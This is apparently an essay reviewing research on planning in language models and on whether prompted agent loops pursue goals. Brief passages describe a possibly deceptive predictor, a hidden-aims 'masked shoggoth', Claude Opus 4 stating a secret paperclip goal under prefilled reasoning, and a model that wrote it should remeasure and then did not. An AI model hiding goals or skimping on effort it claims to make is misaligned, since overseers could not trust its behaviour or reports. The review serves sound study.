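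The evidence for planning is that the words leading up to the rhyme change along with it. A changed rhyme alone would not be enough, because adding this difference at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself, and a model that didn't plan ahead would also switch to the new rhyme. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

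To measure this, Maar and colleagues removed the last words of the second lines and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. In every model, including base versions, the word it supplied fitted the missing rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it must have been leading up to that rhyme. Lines written under the interference led up to the new rhyme at similar rates. Larger models scored higher, and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than their base versions.

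In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found the evidence from couplets less convincing. They studied instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In their simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the largest model's features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying these features by five greatly improved answers in cases the models had got wrong, even in the middle-sized models.

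A similar test involved counting. If there were five dogs and four went away, the choice between "there is" and "there are" depends on a number the model has not yet written. Smaller models could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. Their largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and inserting features for a different rhyme worked in about 40% of cases. But the words the model then wrote in the middle of the line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, although the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which may have hidden a smaller contribution from the earlier words. They note that their larger models' results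 were at least moving towards planning.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the text only just before that word, so this model improvised where Haiku had planned. They then compared the base and tuned versions more directly, using 60 short Python tasks that the tuned version could solve. Their method identified planning in 13 of the tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

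The comparison favours the tuned version because the researchers chose tasks that it could solve. That selection doesn't explain why all six of the base model's failures were on planning tasks. If the failures had been spread randomly across the 24 tasks, all six would have landed on planning tasks about one time in 78.

In one of the failures, the task was to give the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The base model had features for the "2" in this formula and also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the right formula. In another failure, the task was to arrange some digits into the largest possible number. The tuned model was planning a command to sort the digits, while the base model was planning to write "max", and the researchers found no sign of a competing plan to sort. Nainani and colleagues conclude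 that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The first case supports this conclusion better than the second, because there the base model could already produce the right formula once the minus sign was suppressed.

### Information that a model has but does not use

Researchers can easily mistake predictability for planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model plans its response if one can predict properties of that response, such as its length, from the model's internal state before the first word. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable far ahead without planning. They tested the idea by swapping models' internal states between prompts for short stories that would each go on to mention an animal. After the swap, the other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

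Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap in couplets. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, but didn't say whether these were base or tuned versions. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of attempts at the best layer of the network, while the other models almost never did. Those models instead use information from the last word of the first line when they produce the rhyme.

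The 63% is an average over five pairs of prompts, and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The contrast with the other models is large enough to hold despite that variation, so Haiku's way of planning a rhyme is not how models in general do it. It also doesn't seem to require post-training, because Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break in both the base and the tuned version of Gemma3 27B.

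### Moving blocks

Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead takes much less planning than organising a sequence of actions. PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues have developed since 2022, tests the latter. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves lettered blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the rules: the hand can pick up, put down, stack or unstack a block, but it can hold only one at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

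Suppose block C sits on block A, with block B beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The correct plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which takes six actions. Putting A on B as soon as A is clear achieves half the goal, but B can't go onto C while A is on top of it, so the planner has to undo that move. To avoid this, a planner has to track where every block will be after each move and see that achieving the obvious half of the goal first prevents the other half.

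*Search, Fail, Recover* reports that standard language models consistently fail on problems with more than a few blocks, even when prompted to reason step by step. Kambhampati and colleagues gave a general reason in 2024, arguing that a system that spends constant time on each token can't by itself be reasoning in a principled way. This argument is weaker when the model can write out its steps.

Another worry is that models succeed by recognising familiar words, which may let them draw on common-sense knowledge about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but replaces the words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". Renaming doesn't affect a program that works only from the rules. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) used this version alongside 600 ordinary problems of three to five blocks to see how much common-sense knowledge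 helped and how much the renaming hurt performance.

Some models did much worse when the names in the tasks were changed. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the standard tasks and none of the renamed ones. These tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems need at most 16 steps. Some of the competition tasks have as many as 477 blocks and require more than 1,000 steps.

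Newer models do far better on the standard tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, more than Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program. In two domains with repetitive patterns of action, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 all matched or beat every conventional planner tested.

At least one recent model scores close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four PlanBench problem sets, two of them with disguised wording. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%, with a standard deviation of only one percentage point across the sets, so the disguised wording can't have lowered its score much. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.7%. GPT-5.4, also a recent model, was still an unreliable planner without help. It did much worse on its own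 than inside a pipeline built around PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, where it scored 100% on three sets and more than 90% on the fourth.

These scores refute the strong claim that nothing built on a text predictor can plan. We can learn little from them about what prediction contributed, because none of these systems is a base model, and reinforcement learning trained the strongest to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1, which had post-training but not of that kind, failed completely when the words were unfamiliar.

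### A choice that training fails to teach

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a simple task on which a model doesn't learn to plan, even though some of the tokens it must predict depend on a plan. One might expect it to learn eventually, because training corrects a model wherever its predictions are poor.

The task uses a star with several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The model sees a shuffled list of all the links, plus the numbers at the centre and at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. In one example, the centre is 17 and the goal is 40. One of the five arms runs from 17 to 31 to 12 to 40, and another runs from 17 to 4 to 29 to 8. Nothing near the centre shows whether the first step should be 31 or 4, but the path is easy to find by working back from the goal, since only 12 leads to 40 and only 31 leads to 12.

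During training, the model's input always includes the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, a setup called teacher forcing. Once the input includes 17 and 31, the model can find 12 by looking for the link that begins with 31, and then find 40 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. The shortcut predicts every number perfectly except the first one after the centre, where it leaves five equally good candidates.

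The model keeps getting that number wrong, with a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, each time, so training keeps pushing it to improve. But the right answer requires a chain of look-ups backwards from the goal, and a network that has learned only part of the chain guesses no better than before. Without the shortcut, the network could learn the chain in stages. It would learn to find 12 by going one link back from the goal, and could then build on that to find 31. The shortcut makes the first stage unnecessary, so the network doesn't learn it and has nothing to build on for the second. More data doesn't help, because the shortcut also fits every additional example.

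When the trained model has to write a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it without error to its end, which is usually the wrong one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the general problem that a model sees only correct earlier tokens in training but has to continue from its own tokens in use. With five arms of 100 points each, the average loss would be only 0.023 bits per token, which is too low to suggest that the model fails 80% of the time.

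One remedy is to remove the shortcut by hiding the earlier parts of the answer during training, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the question. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that this did not work consistently, but interprets its partial success as further evidence that the correct prefixes cause the failure. It also describes the broader conjecture behind the example, that similar failures may affect more complex planning tasks.

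Changing the text can also prevent the failure, at least in principle. If the answer runs backwards from the goal to the centre, every step is a simple look-up. A model could write the path backwards as rough work, then copy it out in the right order. So the failure requires both training on correct prefixes and text that gives the solution without the search. Finished human writing often leaves out the search, but an outline or a comment above a piece of code states the goal before the steps.

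Planning is probably easier to learn from real language than from the star task, because partial foresight helps with prediction in language. A rough idea of the coming rhyme makes several words in the line slightly easier to predict, whereas working out half of the backward chain doesn't help at all. This would explain how base models learned to plan for rhymes despite the shortcut. Hanna and Ameisen still suspect that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. If a model fails to anticipate "accountant" and prefers "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, might increase the pressure. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

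### How far ahead?

Models seem to plan only a short way ahead in ordinary prose. As a control for their work on couplets, Ma and Rui tried to predict upcoming tokens from three models' internal states during general text. At eight tokens ahead, their classifier did no better than guessing from how common each word is. It did much better in couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average. Models seem to carry information that far when the form of the text makes it useful. These results may underestimate how far ahead models plan, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated way.

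Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained further with reinforcement learning, so neither was a base model. One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Until the model had counted the last digit, its internal state predicted the final answer no better than chance. Accuracy then jumped above 90%. On easier questions, the internal state sometimes contained a rough hint of the answer near the start.

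They conclude that the models are short-sighted and proceed by local steps. The counting task doesn't quite establish this, because a person who counts carefully doesn't know the answer early either, but still has a plan, which is to count to the end. The experiment does show that the model had not worked out the answer silently beforehand and needed the written steps to reach it.

The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Training on prediction alone produces some planning, since base models with as few as a billion parameters prepare for words they have not yet written. Researchers have shown this only over a phrase, a line of verse or a few pieces of code, and even there the same model may plan on one task and improvise on the next. None of these experiments found a base model that held a plan of many steps in its internal activity. The long plans on record come from models with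 extensive later training. Anyone who wants a base model to follow a longer plan will probably have to put that plan in the prompt, where the model can read it at every step.

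## How do a few examples and a loop turn a predictor into an actor?

A simple way to keep a plan in the prompt is to have the model continue a log of somebody carrying out a task. The prompt begins with one or more finished logs of thoughts, actions and observations, where an observation is the text that came back after an action. Then comes a new goal and a log that has only just begun. The likeliest continuation is the next thought and action of somebody working towards that goal, and a short program does the rest:

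```
text = exemplars + goal + first observation
repeat up to 30 times:
    output = the model's continuation of text, cut off before "Observation"
    action = the part of output after "Action"
    text = text + output
    if action is "finish": stop
    text = text + "Observation: " + the result of carrying out action
```

The program has to stop the model just before each observation and paste in the real one. In the examples an observation follows every action, so without this cut the model would write the observation too. It would invent a cupboard with a mug in it and finish a plausible story while nothing happened outside the text. The limit of 30 ends any run in which the model never writes "finish".

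Suppose a simulated robot has to put a clean mug on the desk, and the exemplar shows somebody washing a fork and putting it in a drawer. A run might go like this:

| Call | Thought the model writes | Action the model writes | Observation the program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find a mug. Mugs are usually in a cupboard. | open cupboard | The cupboard holds two plates. |
| 2 | There is no mug here. There may be one in the sink. | look in sink | There is a dirty mug in the sink. |
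| 3 | The mug has to be clean first. | wash mug | You are holding a clean mug. |
| 4 | Now I can take it to the desk. | put mug on desk | The mug is on the desk. |
| 5 | The task is done. | finish | |

The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, but the prompt contains a record of the earlier steps. By the second call it shows that the cupboard held only plates, and a sensible log would continue with a search somewhere else. The decision to wash the mug could have come from the word "clean" in the goal, from what the model had learned about dirty mugs, or from the fork in the example. We can't tell which from a single run, and much of the dispute about these systems is over where such decisions come from.

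### Prediction as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The loop gets one from the predictor without changing it. If g is the goal, h is everything else in the text so far, and the action a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, then

π(a | g, h) = p(a₁ | g, h) × p(a₂ | g, h, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | g, h, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The policy on the left side of the equation is a product of ordinary next-token predictions. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still defines a language agent this way, as a distribution over actions given the goal, the history and the latest observation.

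In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers, Yao and colleagues compare language models to production systems, an old formalism made up of rules for rewriting strings. A rule might turn the string X into XY. A language model also extends X, but it assigns probabilities to many possible Ys. The rules determine only which strings can follow from which. An algorithm also needs control flow, which determines which rule to apply and when to stop. In an agent, the prompt and the loop supply the control flow.

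This policy gives the probability that such a log continues with a certain action, which is different from the probability that the action works. Karvonen's chess model predicted worse moves when the position looked like one weak players would reach, and a log full of blunders might similarly make further blunders more likely. If so, an example indicates both what the character in the log is trying to do and how competent it is.

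### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version of this design. Its name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Robot planners from 2022, such as SayCan, already used language models to choose actions. ReAct also lets the model write free-form thoughts between actions. Formally, a thought is another kind of action, but it only adds to the text on which later predictions depend and has no effect on the environment.

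The main model was Google's PaLM-540B, with 540 billion parameters, which the researchers left frozen. Since PaLM was a base model, any success had to come from next-token prediction, the exemplars and the scaffold. They tried it on four tasks:

- HotpotQA has questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer.
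- FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia with the same three actions.
- ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Some tasks take an expert more than 50 steps.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140.

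For comparison, the researchers removed the thoughts from the exemplars, so that the model only acted.

| Task | Exemplars in the prompt | Actions only | Thoughts and actions | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6 | 25.7% | 27.4% | 67.5% |
| FEVER | 3 | 58.9% | 60.9% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld, best prompt | 2 | 45% | 71% | 37% |
| WebShop | 1 | 30.1% | 40.0% | 29.1% |

The trained system in ALFWorld, called BUTLER, had learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. The one in WebShop had learned from 1,012 human trajectories, and adding reinforcement learning on 10,587 shopping instructions did not improve it. Remarkably, a text predictor given one or two examples beat both, although human experts still did better in WebShop, with a success rate of 59.6%.

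The 71% overstates the result somewhat, because it is the best of six prompts. The average was 57% and the worst was 48%, which is still better than the best prompt without thoughts. BUTLER was also a fairly weak baseline. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that another team had done much better than BUTLER by fine-tuning GPT-2, a much smaller model, on 3,553 tasks. They left that result out of the comparison because the model was trained on all six types of task together. ReAct therefore shows that a base model in a loop can finish more than half of these household tasks, but not that prompting beats training.

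The loop helped less with factual questions. On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly better without Wikipedia, scoring 29.4% by writing out its reasoning before answering. The best method scored 35.1%. It started with the loop and, if the loop had not produced an answer within seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 answers that PaLM had reached by writing out its reasoning.

Yao and colleagues read through 50 successful and 50 failed HotpotQA runs in which the model could search Wikipedia. None of the failures came from made-up facts, which caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without Wikipedia. Real observations thus solved that problem, but the model often handled them badly. Faulty reasoning, including repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of the failures. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful, and in 29% the answer was right but did not match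 the expected wording.

Model size also mattered. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods tested on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, it was the best, and the 8-billion model outperformed the 62-billion model prompted with any of the four methods. This fits the claim that a few examples are enough only when the predictor is strong, but it also shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning can help more than a much larger model. In ALFWorld, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions scored 78.4% with the prompt that worked best for PaLM, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may explain the result.

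### Do exemplars teach or select?

The idea that examples locate a task the model has already learned comes from *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. Their test case was translation from French to English. Ten pairs of sentences can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have learned nearly all of its French in training. The pairs only show that the text is a series of translations.

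Reynolds and McDonell scored translations by overlap with a reference translation. Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, scored 18.7 with OpenAI's original prompt format and no examples, and 27.9 with ten. They then changed the format, writing "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it. The new format scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. With one example the score fell to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. When the original format failed without examples, the model had often written another French sentence, or a row of underscores for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation.

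The result was less clear for Babbage, a smaller model, which scored 23.5 with the new format and no examples and 25.1 with the old format and ten examples. OpenAI's published score of 38.3, for a model of Curie's presumed size with 64 examples, was also higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained. They acknowledge that they tested only one illustrative task. Still, the results are good evidence that a low score without examples may only mean that the prompt was unclear.

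In household tasks, unlike in translation, an example can supply the exact commands that the simulator accepts and the order of the steps (find the object, heat it, put it down). PaLM must still have learned from its training text that mugs are in cupboards and that people wash things in sinks, since two example logs can't cover every object in a house. Researchers have to change the examples to find out how much the model takes from them.

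### Exemplars from the wrong task

In ReAct's ALFWorld tests, the exemplars always showed the same type of task as the test, so a heating task came with two logs of heating tasks. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, varied the exemplars for four newer models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. With matching exemplars, the models solved between 23% and 57% of the tasks. When both exemplars came from a different type of task, no model solved more than 7%, and GPT-4 solved none. Six exemplars, one of each type, worked about as well as two matching ones for the three models that had room for them. The models therefore needed a relevant exemplar but could find it among several.

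Part of this collapse may occur because the original prompt introduces the examples with two short sentences and doesn't list the game's commands. If a heating task comes with two logs of somebody putting objects away, the model hasn't seen the command for using the microwave and has to guess its wording, as a person would.

In two further tests, GPT-3.5-Instruct did worse even though the exemplars showed every command it needed. In one, the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, which only requires repeating the same commands. Success fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the exemplars showed a heating task, which includes putting an object in the microwave, and the task was simply to put an object somewhere. Success fell from 18% to zero. Tasks with two objects are hard anyway. PaLM averaged only 24% on them with matching exemplars, and *SGG-ReflAct*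 (2026) found them the hardest type for all three models it tested. Even so, these two tests are the best evidence that the models were following the exemplar's sequence of steps more than working out their own.

Small changes in wording also mattered for some models. Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but left the game unchanged. Because the game recognises only "cabinet", a model that copies "cupboard" from the exemplars will fail however well it plans. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct's rose slightly.

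The content of the thoughts in the examples mattered surprisingly little for the GPT models, which did about as well or better when the researchers replaced those thoughts with generic encouragement to work step by step. Claude 3 Opus, however, fell from 56.6% to 30%. Putting two failed actions into each example raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 50%. Mistakes in the log would be expected to lead to more mistakes, but perhaps they didn't here because the logs also show the character recovering. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time.

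Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the exemplar, and that their apparent reasoning came from its similarity to the task. The claim about retrieval is well supported for these models and prompts, but the claim about reasoning is harder to accept because the scores depend so much on format. In the later peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a version of GPT-4 solved 26.7% of the tasks with ReAct prompts and 70% with the thoughts removed from the same exemplars. The ReAct score therefore understates what the model can do. Post-training may be one reason, since it teaches chat models to answer people, and a raw log to continue is an awkward input for them. All four of the original models had gone through post-training, so we can't tell from the study how PaLM would have performed with mismatched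 exemplars. Format doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with mismatched exemplars when all the thoughts came at the start of the log.

Bhambri and colleagues also failed to reproduce ReAct's 40% in WebShop, where none of their six models scored more than 8% with ReAct prompts. They suggest that their randomly sampled instructions had less in common with the exemplar. I wouldn't rest much on this explanation, because ReAct had already used a single exemplar for 500 varied instructions.

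### What the prompt writer supplies

The objection to the second premise is that the person who writes the examples has done part of the planning. For ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues annotated three trajectories for each of the six types of task, and somebody had to know the type of each new task to choose the right ones. In the thoughts they wrote for these trajectories, they broke the goal into steps and chose where to look first. If the new task has the same structure, the model only has to substitute a soap bottle for a spray bottle, search different places and keep track of where it is. That is still more than copying, because the rooms differ and the search can go wrong in new ways. But if a person has to solve a closely related task in advance for every task the model is given, getting an agent this way still takes considerable human work.

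The usual reply is that later models don't need examples in the prompt. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) includes an ALFWorld prompt with no examples.

The prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* explains the game in a few sentences, asks for a thought and an action in a fixed format, and leaves the rest to the model. At each turn the program also lists the available actions, which helps the model. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that providing the valid actions changes success rates in ALFWorld and a similar science game by roughly 10% to 20%. But the model still has to plan which actions to take and in what order, so the strongest form of the objection doesn't apply to an agent that works from such a prompt.

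A strong model still seems to need the prompt mostly for format. *MCP-Zero* (2025), which has models write requests for the tools they need, found that one example improved accuracy only marginally. It explains that the example shows what a request should look like and what each field means. The label "zero-shot" normally means that the prompt has no examples, but *FlowPlan* (2025) uses it for a household planner whose prompt contains one example to set the output format.

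A capable model can still fail if it gets the format wrong. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept writing commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise, and their ReAct runs got stuck. Qwen3-235B averaged 61% with ReAct, scoring 96% on the simplest type of task and 38% on cooling tasks.

A model can also produce its own examples. In *PLAY2PROMPT* (2025), it tries out a tool, reads the results and error messages, and writes examples of the tool's use for later prompts. Lu and colleagues have an agent store lessons from its own successful and failed steps and retrieve them when they seem relevant. These lessons, combined with a step that predicts the results of several candidate actions, raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in ALFWorld from 38.8% with plain ReAct to 64.9%, without changing the model's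 parameters. No person had to write the lessons, but the method needs considerably more scaffolding than the seven lines of pseudocode above.

Other results are less encouraging. *SCRIBE* (2025) gave a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model a web search tool it had not seen in training, along with 27 questions designed to require it. The model used the tool for nine of them. *GenTool* (2025) found that related demonstrations lowered the tool-use scores of several GPT models, and concluded that such models rely on memorised knowledge and haven't acquired the skill. This conclusion seems too strong, because the drop could equally be the kind of contamination that Reynolds and McDonell saw with a single translation example.

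A bigger weakness in the reply is that the models that need no exemplars have had post-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models do significantly better than base models when the prompt has no examples, and that such prompts tend to fail when the format is new. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how training can replace the exemplars. They start reinforcement learning with examples of tool use in the prompt and gradually remove them, until the model calls the tools without any. The user of such a model writes no exemplars because its developers supplied them during training. Although its success is good evidence that an agent can need very little prompting, it is weak evidence that a base model could do the same.

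## Does the prompted system pursue a goal, or only write like something that does?

In the household example, a network trained to continue text writes "I need to find a mug", and the loop carries out the actions the network writes until a clean mug is on the desk. We could say the system wanted the mug there, or that it wrote a convincing log of somebody who did. Both descriptions fit everything that happened, so people who agree that the loop works can still disagree about whether it produced an agent or an imitation of one.

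### A rule and the things it generates

The best-known answer comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay that janus published through Conjecture, an AI safety company. It compares a text predictor to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any state of the world develops from one moment to the next, and a predictor determines, with some randomness, how any text develops from one token to the next. The same laws govern a rock and a person walking home, but the person's goal of getting home is not a goal of the laws. janus calls the predictor a simulator and the characters and processes it generates simulacra.

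When a student fails an exam, we blame the student, not physics, even though the pen moved according to physical laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may only reflect the character that the prompt set up, and another prompt might produce a character who knows the answer. The comparison is about what happens when a program repeatedly samples from the predictor, and it doesn't require the network to contain a small replica of the writer's brain.

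janus gives two main reasons for denying that the predictor has goals of its own. One is that the same network will write both sides of a quarrel, and will let a character fail if failure suits the story. The other concerns training. An agent that cared about predicting text would try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Next-token training rewards none of this, because the training program scores each prediction against text that already exists, and the network's output never affects what comes next. janus uses this point against a remark by Gwern, that anyone who uses GPT for long enough comes to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. That description adds a player behind the roles, and janus had seen no evidence of one.

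The argument from training makes it unlikely that the predictor has hidden goals of its own, but can't rule it out, since a network may contain things its training objective didn't call for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) separates two risks of using a powerful predictor. The predictor might itself be a deceptive agent, or it might only be predicting humans who produce unsafe outputs. A better prompt could help with unsafe predicted humans by selecting different people to predict, but it would do little about a deceptive predictor, which would be there whatever the prompt described.

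### Where the agency is

If janus is right, GPT alone is not an agent, but a character in its text can be one, and so can the system of network, prompt and loop. The goal can belong to the prompt rather than the network. This answers the old objection that a predictor can't become an agent because it doesn't want anything. Veedrac's paperclip story, which Conjecture's essay cites, relies on the same point.

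But the essay also weakens the argument. Under janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the predictor's own power. A stronger predictor therefore raises the limit but doesn't necessarily make its characters more capable or determined. Human writing is full of people who give up, forget what they were doing or go about things badly, and a better predictor reproduces them more faithfully, much as Karvonen's chess model reproduced weak play. To get a competent character, somebody has to write a prompt that calls for one, and the character then has to stay competent as the text grows.

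### Acting for itself

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to chatbots built on base models. The prompt describes a character, and the model plays it. Unlike an actor who has studied a role, the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some out.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer consistently without ever choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They add in a footnote that this is easy to fix, for instance by having the chatbot record its choice in a monologue that the user can't see. A loop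 that keeps the goal and the plan in the prompt does much the same for goals.

Even so, a goal that exists only in a prompt seems to fall short of a goal in the demanding sense. Shanahan and colleagues write that a chatbot acts, but not "for itself". A person who wants a clean mug will still want it after a change of subject, and won't start working towards a dirty one because someone else edited a line of text. A prompted system may well switch goals after such an edit, and nothing in it need resist the change.

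The usual reply is that a system's effects depend on its behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues make this reply themselves, calling the distinction "a little moot" once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account. A user who sends money to a fraudster's account loses it even if the fraudster was only a role. The reply is persuasive about harm, and it applies equally to useful work. But a goal the system actually pursues and one that exists only as text should also lead to different behaviour over time, which researchers can test. If the goal exists only as text, more text should be able to dislodge it, and the effort behind it should depend on how the prompt portrays the character.

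### The Assistant as a character

Almost all the systems researchers have tested this way are post-trained assistants, and Shanahan and colleagues warned that fine-tuning might blur the distinction between simulator and simulacra. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the distinction largely holds. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

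In one example, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants. They also wrote the opening of its private reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. They think that when the text called for a secret goal, the network drew on stories about AI, where making paperclips is a stock example.

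They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, which they call the masked shoggoth after a fictional monster, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims beyond a plausible simulation. janus's argument from training doesn't help much in choosing between these views, because reinforcement learning does score a model on what its own outputs lead to.

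### Does a model use the ability it has?

A model can fail because a task is beyond it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

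GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it does no better than it would by choosing at random.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks from a set of three to five, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. The researchers also tested how well each model measures blocks as a separate task, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well.

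With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17.5 cm. In an invented example, a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.4 cm. It gains 1.4 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2.3 cm, so its score is about 0.6.

The other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, the model had to build the towers while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 random seeds for each task. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

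Most of the models did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without remeasuring. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block in the task.

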